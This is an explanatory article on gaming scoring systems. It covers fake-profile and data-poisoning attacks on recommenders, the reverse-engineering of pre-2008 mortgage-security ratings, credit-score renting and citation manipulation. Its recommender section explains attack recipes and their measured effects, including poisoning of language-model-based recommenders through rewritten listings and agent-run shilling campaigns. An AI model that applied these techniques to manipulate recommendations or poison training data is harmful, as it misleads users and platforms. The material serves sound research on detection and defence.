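The standard attacks differ in how they fill in the middle two parts, and so in what the attacker has to know:

| Push attack | Selected items | Filler ratings | What the attacker must know |
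|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Spread around the site's overall average | That average, which is easy to estimate |
| Average | None | Spread around each item's own average | The average rating of every filler item |
| Bandwagon | A few bestsellers, rated 5 | As in the random attack | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Favourites of one audience, rated 5 | The lowest rating | What that audience likes |

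Many sites display average ratings, so even the average attack may take more patience than skill.

Researchers mostly measure an attack's success in two ways. Prediction shift is the predicted rating after the attack minus the prediction before it, averaged over users. The hit ratio is the share of users whose list of top recommendations includes the target. The same prediction shift can affect the hit ratio differently, because raising a film's predicted rating from 2 to 3 stars may not get it onto anyone's list, while raising it from 4 to 5 probably will.

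### Experiments with film ratings

Lam and Riedl belonged to the University of Minnesota group that runs MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They took about a million ratings by 7,463 users and attacked 22 films at once, adding 25, 50 or 100 fake users. They tried pushing and nuking, random and average attacks, and two algorithms. One was user-based and the other item-based, which compares films instead of people. MovieLens users typically stopped looking within the first 40 recommendations, so the pair also counted how many of the 22 films appeared in the average user's top 40. With 100 fake users pushing the films, their figures work out as follows:

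| Algorithm | Attack | Prediction shift | Target films in the top 40, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | 0.83 | 0.57 → 10.0 |
| User-based | Average | 1.30 | 0.57 → 11.5 |
| Item-based | Random | 0.07 | 0.24 → 0.8 |
| Item-based | Average | 0.47 | 0.24 → 0.5 |

Fake profiles making up just over 1% of users could fill more than a quarter of everyone's top 40 on the user-based system. Films with few ratings gained most, which is worrying because new products have few ratings and sellers have the strongest reason to push them. The site's average error never grew by more than 0.023 stars, so an operator watching only that number might not notice the attack. However, each fake profile rated every film on the site, which would be easy to spot.

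*Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (Mobasher et al., 2007) showed that fake profiles can be much less conspicuous. It used a smaller MovieLens dataset of 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. On a user-based system, average-attack profiles that rated only 3% of the films, or about 50, could lift a film from the typical 3.6 stars to the top of the scale. A bandwagon attack with one blockbuster and the same amount of filler raised its target nearly as far and got it onto more recommendation lists. The bandwagon attack needs no data from the site, so hiding the average ratings would be a weak defence.

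Nuke attacks differ from push attacks in more than direction. The most effective nuke attack against the user-based system was one of the simplest. It gave the target film one star and a random set of other films five stars. Low ratings are rare on MovieLens, so a few of them have a large effect.

### Why item-based systems resisted some attacks

An item-based system looks for films with a similar pattern of ratings to the target and averages Alice's own ratings of them:

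predicted rating = [the sum of s(j) × Alice's rating of j] / [the sum of s(j)]

where s(j) is the similarity between film j and the target. An attacker can't change Alice's ratings, only which films the system considers similar. Random and average attacks do this badly, because they give the target five stars but don't tie it to any particular film that Alice likes.

*Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) proposed the segment attack to make that connection. To push a horror film, each fake profile gives five stars to the target and some famous horror films, and one star to everything else it rates. To compare two films, the similarity formula subtracts each user's average rating from that user's ratings of both films, multiplies the two differences, and adds up the products across users before scaling them.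 A fake that gives five stars to the target and five horror classics, and one star to 54 other films, has an average of 1.4, so it contributes 3.6 × 3.6, or about 13, to the sum for the target and one of the classics. A real fan with an average of 3.6 who gives both films five stars contributes only 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2. If Alice gave *Alien*, *Psycho* and *Jaws* five stars and they become the target's closest matches, the system will predict that she would give the target five stars too.

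In *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues measured how fake profiles changed predicted ratings for people who had given at least four stars to three of five horror films. Ten fake profiles raised the item-based algorithm's predicted rating for these fans by about 0.6 stars, while the effect on the average user was unremarkable.

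The blog post *Attacking recommender systems* (2008) argues that personalisation makes spam less profitable, because a fake profile affects only the users it resembles, whereas spam that tops a list of the most popular articles reaches everybody. Personalisation does limit reach, but the segment attack still reaches the people most likely to buy. The producer of a horror film loses little if the system never recommends it to fans of romantic comedies, who might have complained about it.

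### Finding the fakes

Some detectors examine one profile at a time. Williams and colleagues trained a classifier on two statistics. One adds up how far a user's ratings differ from each film's average, giving more weight to films that few people have rated. The other is the gap between the user's top-rated films and the rest, which is very large in a segment attack. On average, the classifier caught all nine attack profiles in a test and wrongly flagged 0.7 of 943 real users. On a site with 10 million users, the same false positive rate would affect about 7,400 people. The test attacks followed the same recipe as the training attacks, though with different films, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier would detect other recipes.

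Other detectors look for clusters of profiles whose ratings rise and fall together, because one attacker's profiles tend to resemble each other more than real people's do. This worked well in tests against the standard attacks, but the researchers had told the program how many fakes to remove. A real operator wouldn't know the number, or whether there were any. Another method splits a user's neighbours into two groups and discards the suspicious one. When researchers ran it on a system that nobody had attacked, it discarded enough honest ratings to increase the prediction error by about 10%.

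Attackers can adapt by choosing filler from popular films, as real viewers do, and by making their profiles less alike. In *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems*, Cheng and Hurley (2009) designed varied profiles to defeat detectors based on clustering, as well as recommenders that had seemed robust because they group users before making predictions. With fakes equal to 5% of users, the attack increased the number of predictions of four stars or more by about 40% in one such recommender, compared with 10% for an ordinary average attack.

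Detection still makes manipulation harder. Williams and colleagues expected that more realistic profiles would each have less influence, so the attacker would need more of them, and a large batch of new accounts is suspicious. But detectors can't settle every case, because some coordinated ratings come from real people. In 2008 fans of the video game *Spore* flooded its Amazon page to protest against its copy-protection software. Their complaint was genuine, even if their ratings revealed little about how the game played.

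A site can also limit a user's influence until that user's ratings have helped to predict other people's. Researchers have proved that this can cap the damage from a given number of fake profiles. The drawback, similar to TrustRank's, is that honest newcomers also have little influence. *PORE* (2023) also aims for provable protection, and measures an attack by how much of a user's recommendation list it changes.

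### Letting a computer choose the fake ratings

Many newer recommenders use matrix factorization. They describe each user and each film with a short list of numbers, multiply the two lists entry by entry, and add up the products to predict a rating. Suppose the first number stands for horror and the second for romance. If Alice's numbers are 1 and 0.2 and a film's are 2 and 3, her predicted rating is 1 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6. The system learns these numbers by fitting them to the ratings it has, so fake profiles that give high ratings to horror films and to this one might change the film's numbers to 4.5 and 1, raising Alice's predicted rating to 4.7.

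The attacker's difficulty is that every fake rating can change what the system learns about everything else. *SemanticShield* (2025), which proposes using a language model to detect fake profiles, states this as a problem with two levels:

- the attacker chooses fake ratings F to make A(θ) as large as possible
- the recommender chooses θ to make L(R + F) as small as possible

R is the set of real ratings, θ is everything the recommender learns, L is its training error, and A measures how well the target does. In principle, the attacker tries some fake ratings, retrains a copy of the recommender, checks how well the target does and adjusts the ratings. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2016) showed how to compute nearly optimal fake ratings for matrix factorization, either to promote chosen items or to make all the predictions worse. It also showed how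 to make the fake users behave much like normal ones.

Researchers then did the same for other designs. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) optimised fake ratings for systems that follow links between users and items. It also describes an earlier attack that needed no ratings. In that attack, fake users visit two items together so that the site recommends one to people looking at the other.

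Optimised attacks don't always achieve much. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) reports a hit ratio of 0.0099 for its attack on a neural network recommender, with randomly chosen targets. The best of the simpler attacks reached 0.0069 when the attackers saw only 30% of the ratings. Per million users, 9,900 people would see the item instead of 6,900. A seller might value the extra 3,000, but about 99% of users still wouldn't see the item.

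Recent work tries to make fake profiles both effective and believable. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) generates profiles for systems that use other information as well as ratings. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds fake users with a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind many image generators. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses one AI agent to coordinate others that switch roles as the campaign develops. This attack promoted targets better than earlier attacks with the same budget and made common detectors less effective. It also did less harm to other recommendations, which helps the attacker because users who still get good suggestions have less reason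 to complain.

### Recommenders built on language models

Some recommenders now use a language model to predict what a user would like next, which gives attackers more to manipulate. The model's input may include item titles and descriptions as well as user behaviour, so a seller might influence its recommendations by rewriting a listing, without creating any accounts. A detector that looks for fake users would miss this attack.

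Researchers are adapting their attacks accordingly. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) covers the usual case, in which an outside attacker can't see the instructions the recommender gives its model. *VENOMREC* (2026) attacks recommenders that combine different kinds of data, such as text and images, and *AlignPoison* (2026) attacks ones that generate recommendations instead of scoring a list of candidates.

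The users of a recommender system may also be AI agents. *The Like Trap* (2026) studies poisoning attacks on agents whose feed selects posts by similarity, using the recommender from OASIS, a simulated social network. Most earlier attacks tried to promote an item to everyone, but these attacks target the agents themselves. An agent could be a more valuable target than a person if it acts on posts that a person would scroll past.

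### Live platforms and what attackers can know

Nearly all of these results come from datasets or simulations. Fake profiles equal to 1% of users would number ten in the small MovieLens dataset but a million on a site with 100 million users. An attacker may need far fewer to target a new item that hardly anyone has rated, so Lam and Riedl advised sites to get early ratings from critics or trusted volunteers.

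There is little public evidence of such attacks on working recommenders. Lam and Riedl mention that Amazon had found abuse of its recommenders at least twice, and that eBay users bought good feedback. One long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were shilling new films there, but the researchers looked hard and found no sign of it. But MovieLens is a research site, so a seller has much less to gain there than on Amazon. People buy fake reviews and streaming bots on a large scale, but studies of these measured outcomes such as sales and royalties, not changes in personal recommendations. Companies rarely share data on attacks or detection, according to Data Skeptic's *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, an interview with a Walmart engineer.

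Critics also doubt that attackers could know as much as many experiments assume. *Spattack* (2025) argues that several well-known attacks require most or all of users' interaction history, which real platforms often keep private or spread across many devices. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) lists limited knowledge, cost and the need to stay hidden as the main constraints on a real attacker.

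Attackers may need only partial knowledge of a system. In the neural network test, the hit ratio fell only from 0.0099 to 0.0092 when the attacker saw 30% of the ratings instead of all of them. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) found that its attack on matrix factorization improved as the attacker saw more ratings, but still worked when the attacker didn't know how many numbers the system used to describe each user. Even 30% of a large platform's data would be hard to get, though, because outsiders can copy public reviews but can't see what people clicked on or watched.

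An attacker can get some of this information from the recommender itself. In a probe attack, the attacker opens an account, rates a few popular items and notes the system's recommendations and predicted ratings. These reflect real users' tastes, so the attacker can copy them into fake profiles. On the small MovieLens dataset, with fake profiles equal to 2% of users, a probe attack put the target item in the top ten for 34% of users of a user-based system, compared with 3% for an average attack. Profiles designed around the system's similarity formula reached 65%.

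## Mortgage-security ratings before 2008 and consumer credit scores

An outsider who wants to manipulate a recommender system has to infer how it works from its behaviour. Banks that sold mortgage securities before 2008 had an easier task, because the credit rating agencies published their criteria for these securities and shared their models.

A credit rating grades how likely a debt is to be repaid, from AAA at the top down to C or D. Three agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, issue most ratings. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reproduces Fitch's estimates that 0.19% of AAA corporate bonds default within ten years, compared with 7.26% of those rated BBB−. Anything below BBB− is "junk", which many pension funds may not buy. Banks could also hold less capital against AAA securities than against other investments. A high rating therefore attracted more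 buyers. The seller of the security chose the agency and paid for the rating.

### Pooling and tranching

Suppose a bank buys two bonds, each of which pays $1 or, with a probability of 10%, nothing. It pools them and sells two new securities, called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first dollar of losses, so it pays only if both bonds pay. The senior tranche fails only if both bonds default, which has a probability of

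P(both default) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is each bond's chance of default and ρ is the correlation between defaults. With p at 10%, the senior tranche fails 1% of the time if the bonds are independent, 2.8% of the time if ρ is 0.2, and 10% of the time if ρ is 1. The junior tranche fails 19%, 17.2% and 10% of the time. A higher correlation moves risk from the junior tranche to the senior one but leaves the total unchanged.

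A bank can repeat the process with the junior tranches. If it pools two of these from separate, independent pairs of bonds, the new senior tranche fails only 3.6% of the time. Many mortgage deals worked this way. Banks first turned home loans into mortgage-backed securities, then pooled the riskier tranches into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), whose top tranches again received AAA ratings.

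### How the assumed correlation sets the AAA share

With thousands of loans instead of two, the agencies' software gave each loan a hidden score. Part of this score was common to all the loans, like the state of the economy, and part was the borrower's own luck. A loan defaulted if its score fell low enough. In the simplest version of this model, a very large pool has only a probability α of losing more than a share D of its loans, where

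D = Φ( [Φ⁻¹(p) + √r × Φ⁻¹(1 − α)] / √(1 − r) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is the correlation between two loans' hidden scores (which is higher than the correlation ρ between the defaults themselves). If α is the failure rate allowed for AAA and defaulted loans pay nothing, the bank can sell the remaining 1 − D of the pool as AAA. For loans with a 10% chance of default and an α of 0.1%, the formula gives:

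| Assumed r | Defaults the AAA tranche must survive | Share of the pool rated AAA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.15 | 46% | 54% |
| 0.30 | 69% | 31% |

The loans are the same in every row. S&P's software used values in this range for corporate loans, according to *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009). From December 2005, the software used 0.15 for two companies in the same industry and 0.05 for two in different industries. Earlier versions used 0.30 and zero.

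Repackaging multiplies any error in these assumptions. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, with a 5% chance of default for each bond and a default correlation of 0.2 within each pool. The top 88% of each pool was rated AAA. They then combined the middle tranches, rated just above junk, into a second-round CDO, and the top 94% of that was also rated AAA. When they raised the correlation within the original pools to 0.4, the first-round senior tranches fell to A, while the second-round middle tranche fell from AAA to B, well into junk. When they instead doubled the bonds' chance of default, that tranche's expected payoff halved.

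Mortgage CDOs were much less diversified than they looked. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, examined 534 CDOs backed by other securities. On average, 70% of the collateral was securities backed by home loans and another 19% was tranches of other CDOs, which were also concentrated in housing. About three quarters dated from 2005 and 2006, so a fall in house prices would hit nearly all of it at once.

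### Finding the cheapest pool that earned the rating

For CDOs made of corporate loans, S&P worked backwards from the rating the issuer wanted, as Benmelech and Dlugosz describe:

1. Look up how often corporate bonds with that rating default. For AAA over seven years, the figure was 0.14%.
2. Simulate the pool and find the level of defaults that it has at most a 0.14% chance of exceeding. In their sample this was typically about 41% of the pool.
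3. Check that the tranche would still receive every payment at that level of defaults. The bank arranging the deal ran this simulation.

S&P gave arrangers its CDO Evaluator software for free. One of its outputs, "excess collateral", was the percentage of the pool that the arranger could remove without losing the rating, or had to add to get it. An arranger with excess collateral could swap some safe loans for riskier ones that paid more interest, run the program again and repeat until no excess remained.

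The loan pools in the sample had an average rating of about B, which is junk, yet about 71% of the securities issued against them by value were AAA. Arrangers don't appear to have always gone to the limit of S&P's criteria. In their own simulations, the typical AAA tranche could withstand defaults of 48.5%, about eight percentage points more than S&P required, while the typical BBB tranche exceeded its requirement by only two points. Tuning a deal to the criteria does the most damage when the criteria are wrong about the assets' risk. Arrangers of corporate-loan CDOs had the same software as arrangers of mortgage CDOs, but by early 2009 their deals had suffered much less severe downgrades.

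Rating agencies badly misjudged mortgages before 2008. *Reverse Engineering AAA Ratings* (2010) quotes an April 2010 New York Times report that bankers had tinkered with mortgage deals until the agencies' models produced the desired rating. According to The Daily Beast's summary of that report, banks also hired former agency employees. One tactic was to add a little commercial property to a mortgage pool, which made the formulas treat the pool as more diverse than it was.

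Banks could also exploit the way the agencies used consumer credit scores. The FICO score, which most American lenders use, runs from 300 to 850. In *The Big Short*, Lewis writes that the agencies asked for a pool's average score, which had to be around 615 to get the largest possible share of AAA bonds. A bank could reach that average by lending only to people who scored 615, or by mixing equal numbers of 550s and 680s. If 8% of borrowers at 680 default, 18% at 615 and 40% at 550, then the default rate is 18% in the uniform pool and 24% in the mixed one, because moving from 615 down to 550 adds more defaults than moving up to 680 removes. An agency could have closed this loophole by using every borrower's score instead of the average.

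Banks could also exploit whatever the rating criteria left out. In January 2007 an S&P analyst asked two senior colleagues whether a Goldman Sachs deal needed special care because its loans came from Fremont, a lender with high delinquency rates. One replied that S&P didn't treat Fremont's loans any differently, and the other asked only whether the FICO scores were current. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired a Senate investigation of the agencies, recounts the exchange in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010). Five tranches backed by Fremont loans got AAA ratings that spring, and all five were junk by 2010. If a careless lender's loans sold for less than a careful lender's but counted the same towards the rating, a bank could make money by choosing them.

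### Shopping between agencies

Issuers who reverse-engineer an agency's rule design the security to fit it, whereas in rating shopping they leave the security unchanged and look for the agency with the most lenient rule. Suppose three agencies would require cushions of 18%, 20% and 22% below the AAA tranche of a $500 million pool. By choosing the first, the issuer can sell $10 million more AAA debt than the second would allow. All three agencies may be honest and right on average, but investors see only the rating whose error favours the issuer.

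Benmelech and Dlugosz tested for ratings shopping in about 28,000 tranches. After controlling for the type of security and year of issue, they found that tranches with a single rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008 than those with more than one. Tranches rated only by S&P did worst. This fits the idea that issuers bought a single rating when they could find only one generous agency.

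But it can explain only a small part of the crisis. Just 6% of tranches had a single rating, while more than 80% had two or three. Benmelech and Dlugosz acknowledge that an issuer might still have got lenient ratings from both agencies by threatening to drop one. Their data also end in January 2008, before most of the downgrades.

The evidence on CDOs shows the opposite pattern. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P later fared worse than those rated by only one, which shopping alone would not produce. They favour "catering", in which an agency loosens its own assessment to match a more lenient competitor. The two results need not conflict, because only 35 of the roughly 1,800 single-rated tranches in the Benmelech and Dlugosz sample were CDOs. Shopping may have mattered for some mortgage bonds while catering did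 more to inflate CDO ratings.

### Agencies that relaxed their own standards

Issuers' efforts to meet the rating model's requirements do not fully explain CDOs' AAA ratings, because agencies also departed from the model. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) analysed 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its main model implied. The CDOs that did worst in the model got the biggest upward adjustments. The usual reasons for using judgment, such as features that the model leaves out, explained little of this. CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely, so the analysts' judgment had not corrected a flaw in the model.

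Emails from inside the agencies suggest that fear of losing business was a motive. In 2004, S&P managers planned a meeting about changing the criteria for property CDOs because of an "ongoing threat of losing deals", according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' 2011 report on Levin's investigation. According to the Arizona Daily Star, S&P's move came a week after Moody's introduced a model that let banks sell more top-rated bonds backed by subprime loans, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. In October 2007, when Moody's had already begun to downgrade CDOs, its managers were asked in an email whether they should worry that its share of CDO deals had slipped from more than 98% to 94%.

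S&P also held back stricter models. It revised its CDO model in the summer of 2005 but delayed the change for more than a year, expecting that the new version would force it to downgrade existing CDOs, as Levin describes. In July 2006 it began to require 40% more protection for new BBB subprime securities, and left the old ratings in place. One employee complained that an updated model could have come out months earlier if S&P had not needed to "massage" its figures for subprime and Alt-A loans to protect its market share. (Alt-A loans fall between subprime and prime.)

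One email from a Merrill Lynch banker to Moody's looks less damning when read with the rest of the exchange. The banker agreed to a higher fee on the understanding that Moody's would seek a "middle ground" on the ratings. A longer version of the exchange, which Senate investigators received just before their hearing, shows that Moody's had told Merrill its analysis was independent of the fee.

In 2006 the Dutch bank ABN AMRO created the Rembrandt notes, which used heavy borrowing to bet that large companies would not default. The notes contained no mortgages, but the case shows how a bank could reverse-engineer a rating and how little an agency might check before giving one. ABN AMRO designed the notes to earn an AAA rating under S&P's model, and S&P gave them that rating using assumptions supplied by the bank instead of working them out for itself. Local councils in New South Wales that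 bought the notes lost about 90% of their money. In November 2012 Justice Jayne Jagot of the Federal Court of Australia found the rating misleading and held that no reasonably competent agency would have given it. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2014.

### Falling house prices and mass downgrades

The models might have failed even without any of this pressure. In March 2007 an investment firm asked Fitch what would happen to its subprime ratings if house prices stopped rising. Fitch replied that its model would start to break down, that a long decline of 1% to 2% would break it completely, and that a 2% decline could harm securities rated as high as AA or AAA. Coval and colleagues attribute much of the collapse to such errors, which CDOs magnified, and note that regulators and investors shared the agencies' misplaced confidence. Banks seem to have shared it too. By October 2008 Citigroup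 had written off $34.1 billion on CDOs backed by other securities, and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion, and neither would have held so many if everyone there had understood that the ratings were badly wrong.

Gaming made these errors worse, because issuers had a reason to seek out the loans whose risk the models most underestimated. If a model accidentally rated Fremont's loans too highly, issuers would soon submit many more of them. But the adjustments Griffin and Tang found and the delayed models show that the agencies also made concessions knowingly. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed the drive for market share and pressure from the banks, along with inaccurate models and too few staff. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, also concluded that the agencies' failures were essential to it. On this evidence, the agencies'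 own decisions and mistakes did more damage than ratings shopping, and reverse-engineering determined which securities benefited from them.

During 2007 and 2008 Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of all kinds, nearly a third of which had been AAA. According to Levin, 93% of the AAA subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 had fallen to junk by April 2010, as had 91% of those issued in 2007. Of 30 AAA tranches of CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 were junk by the following summer.

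A downgrade is a revised forecast, so a large downgrade doesn't necessarily mean a large loss. In the simulation by Coval and colleagues, the senior tranche of an ordinary CDO could drop several grades while its expected payoff barely changed. The expected payoffs of second-round CDO tranches could fall much more. By February 2009, financial firms had written off $520 billion, 42% of it from CDOs backed by other securities.

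### The 620 cutoff

Credit scores also affected how carefully lenders examined borrowers. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy American mortgages, issued guidelines that treated a FICO score of 620 as a minimum. Lenders and investors widely adopted this cutoff, and a loan at 621 became easier to sell than one at 619.

The economists Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig used this cutoff to test whether lenders grew careless about loans they expected to sell. Borrowers who score 621 are almost identical to those who score 619, and should default very slightly less often. But among subprime loans with little documentation, borrowers just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below. The economists concluded that lenders had checked the borrowers above 620 less thoroughly because investors would bear the losses.

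Bubb and Kaufman replied that a lender might use a cutoff even if it kept every loan. Suppose a thorough check costs $200 per application. If it prevents $210 of expected losses on a borrower just below 620 and $190 on one just above, it pays to check the first but not the second. Lenders will then approve more loans just above 620, and more of those loans will default. In their main sample, of loans that met Fannie and Freddie's standards, they found that lending and defaults jumped at 620, but the share of loans that lenders sold did not.

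This makes the jump in defaults weaker evidence that selling loans made lenders careless. Selling may still have made them careless with the riskier loans that Keys and colleagues studied, which did become easier to sell at the cutoff. Under both explanations, lenders looked less closely once a borrower had cleared 620. A borrower just below the cutoff who gained two points could therefore get a cheaper loan and avoid scrutiny that might have revealed other problems.

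### Why default models decayed

A score can become less reliable even if no borrower tries to change it. For example, two applicants may both have scores of 600, though one has a steady job and the other is about to be laid off. A loan officer interviews them and turns down the second. The lender's records therefore show defaults only among approved applicants, and a model built from them predicts that, say, 10% of borrowers with a score of 600 will default. Later the lender plans to sell its loans to investors who look only at the score, so it stops interviewing and approves both kinds of applicant. The default rate at 600 rises, but the model still predicts 10%.

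Rajan, Seru and Vig found this pattern in American subprime loans made between 1997 and 2006. As lenders sold more of their loans, the interest rate on a new loan came to depend more on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. These two numbers explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost half in 2006. Models fitted to the early loans increasingly underestimated defaults on the later ones, especially for borrowers about whom a lender would have learned the most from an interview. Benmelech and Dlugosz cite this work as evidence that relying on statistical models led to worse loans.

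This is close to what Goodhart described in monetary policy. The score had predicted well partly because loan officers were using other information alongside it, and they stopped gathering that information once the score was all that buyers would pay for. A rating agency that watched only the average FICO score of each new pool would have seen nothing wrong. S&P eventually responded in November 2007 by raising its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

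### Renting a stranger's credit history

Consumers can also raise their scores directly. An American cardholder can add another person, usually a spouse or child, as an authorized user, who may use the card but doesn't owe the debt. The account's full history then normally appears on that person's credit report. By 2007 websites were charging people hundreds of dollars to become authorized users on the accounts of strangers with excellent credit. This raised the customers' scores, and the cardholders took a share of the fee. The customers usually didn't receive a card.

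Suppose someone has a single, year-old credit card with a $1,000 limit and a $900 balance. Using most of one's available credit lowers a FICO score, and this borrower uses 90%. If the borrower pays to be added to someone else's 15-year-old card with a $19,000 limit and a $100 balance, the total becomes $1,000 out of $20,000, or 5%. The average age of the accounts also rises from one year to eight, but the borrower is no more likely to repay a loan than before.

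Fair Isaac, the company behind the score, announced in 2007 that its next version, FICO 08, would ignore authorized-user accounts. That would have ended the trade, but it would also have penalised people who had built their credit history on a spouse's card, often women. American rules against discrimination in lending require lenders that use credit histories to consider accounts that spouses share. In 2008 the company said instead that FICO 08 would count authorized-user accounts but greatly reduce the benefit of rented ones. It has not published how it identifies the rented ones. Mortgage lenders kept using older versions of the score for years, so the new defence did not protect them.

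Renting an account is clearly gaming, but family accounts are harder to classify. A teenager whose parents add them to a card gains a score without having repaid anything, but that score may partly reflect the help the teenager could get if money ran short.

### Rules after 2008 and private ratings

Prosecutors and regulators went after the agencies once the crisis was over. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims by the US Department of Justice and a group of states that it had inflated its ratings, and Moody's paid nearly $864 million in 2017. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules and gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) an office to inspect the agencies. SEC rules also keep an agency's sales staff out of its rating decisions. To discourage shopping, issuers must make the data they give to the agency they hire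 available to its competitors, who can then publish ratings of their own. (Whether agencies should publish their criteria is a separate question, taken up in "Whether keeping the criteria secret protects a score".)

The issuer still chooses and pays the agency, and the law bars the SEC from dictating how agencies rate. Since 2013 the European Union has required two ratings for structured products. A second rating guards against issuers shopping for the most favorable rating, but it offers little protection if both agencies are competing for the same issuer's business. Most American tranches already had two ratings before the crisis, and among the CDOs that Griffin and colleagues studied, those with two ratings did worse than those with one.

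Dodd-Frank's order did not apply to insurance, which US states regulate. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body, still uses ratings to set how much capital an insurer must hold against each bond. For life insurers, the basic charge is about 3.2% for a bond rated BB+ and 1.3% for one rated BBB+, three grades higher. On a $100 million investment, the higher rating reduces the required capital by about $1.9 million.

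Many of the loans insurers now buy have private ratings, which the rating agency discloses only to the deal's parties and regulators. Smaller agencies issue most private ratings. In 2025 the NAIC published a comparison in which these ratings were, on average, nearly three grades higher than its own staff's assessments of the same investments. It then withdrew the report, saying the text needed editing to prevent misinterpretation. That November Colm Kelleher, the chairman of the Swiss bank UBS, compared insurers' use of small agencies to the shopping for subprime ratings in 2007.

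The comparison covered only about a hundred investments, and a gap between two forecasts doesn't show which is right. The staff may have been too strict, or may have known less about a private loan than the agency did. But outsiders can't check a private rating the way Fitch's questioner did in 2007, and the losses that would show who was right may take years to appear. Since 1 January 2026, the NAIC's staff have been able to challenge a rating that is at least three grades above their own assessment, so an agency that rated every loan two grades too high would stay below the threshold.

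## Citation counts, journal impact factors and university rankings

There is no test of a scientific paper's quality as definite as loan repayment, which rating agencies can check their forecasts against. Hiring committees and funders rarely have time to read all of an applicant's work, so they often count how many later papers cite it or look at which journals published it.

The usual score for a journal is its impact factor, which the data company Clarivate calculates every year from Web of Science, its index of academic publications. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) defines it as follows:

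2025 impact factor = citations in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024 / number of articles and reviews it published in 2023 and 2024

Suppose a journal published 100 articles and reviews in 2023 and 2024 and received 200 citations to them in 2025. Its impact factor is 2.0, and another 50 citations would raise it to 2.5. The editor could supply them by writing one editorial that cites 50 of those papers. Citations from the journal itself count, and the editorial will never increase the denominator because it is neither an article nor a review.

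For individual researchers, the best-known score is the h-index, the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations has an h-index of 4. A hundred more citations of the first paper would not change the index, but one more for the fourth paper and two for the fifth would raise it to 5. Researchers can also raise their own index by citing themselves, even if nobody else reads their papers. If someone writes 40 papers and each cites all the earlier ones, the first 20 have at least 20 citations each, which gives an h-index of 20. Databases can leave out self-citations, so getting other people to cite the papers is a safer way to inflate the index.

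### Editors who demand citations

In 2012 Allen Wilhite and Eric Fong of the University of Alabama in Huntsville published a survey on "coercive citation". They counted a request as coercive if the editor asked only for citations of the editor's own journal, without saying that the paper lacked references or suggesting particular work to add. Rice (2012) gives an example in which the editor of *Leukemia* told an author that only one of 42 references was to *Leukemia* and asked for more.

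According to The Conversation, 40% of the 6,672 survey respondents, all academics in economics, sociology, psychology or business, knew of coercive citation, and half of those had experienced it. *Coercive Self-Citation* (2012) reports that they named 175 of the 832 journals in the study, one 49 times. The five worst offenders were all business journals. Editors mostly targeted young researchers and papers with few authors, which Cogsci.nl, a cognitive science blog, considers shrewd because young authors are easily intimidated and a small team means fewer witnesses. Editors known for coercion may not have to ask for citations. Masip (2012), in *Coercive citations in academic journals*, notes that 86% of respondents thought coercion inappropriate, but 57% said they would add superfluous citations before submitting to a journal known for it.

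*Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research*, a follow-up by Fong and Wilhite (2017), covered 18 disciplines. *Cite-seeing and reviewing* reports that editors had coerced about 14% of some 12,000 respondents. The surveys went to more than 110,000 people, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. But even if none of the people who didn't answer had been coerced, that would still be about 1,700 people.

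Reviewers also game citation counts. In 2024 a hydrogen energy journal published a paper whose authors cited 13 works by the same scientist and stated that these were "completely irrelevant" but that the reviewers had insisted on them. The journal later retracted the paper (Retraction Watch, *Citation issues cost these 20 journals their impact factors this year*, 2025).

An editor can also require all authors to cite certain papers. Retraction Watch's *Controversial editorial practices boost plastic surgeon’s publishing empire* (2026) examined the *International Journal of Surgery*, founded by the surgeon Riaz Agha. His journals told authors to follow and cite guidelines for reporting surgical studies, several of which he had co-written and published in that journal. In 2022 three of these guideline papers received 1,185 citations, which accounted for 3.4 points of the journal's impact factor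 of 15.3. Two popular COVID-19 reviews contributed another five points, so five papers out of roughly 350 produced more than half the score. One reader of the article suggested replacing the mean number of citations with the median, which five papers would hardly affect.

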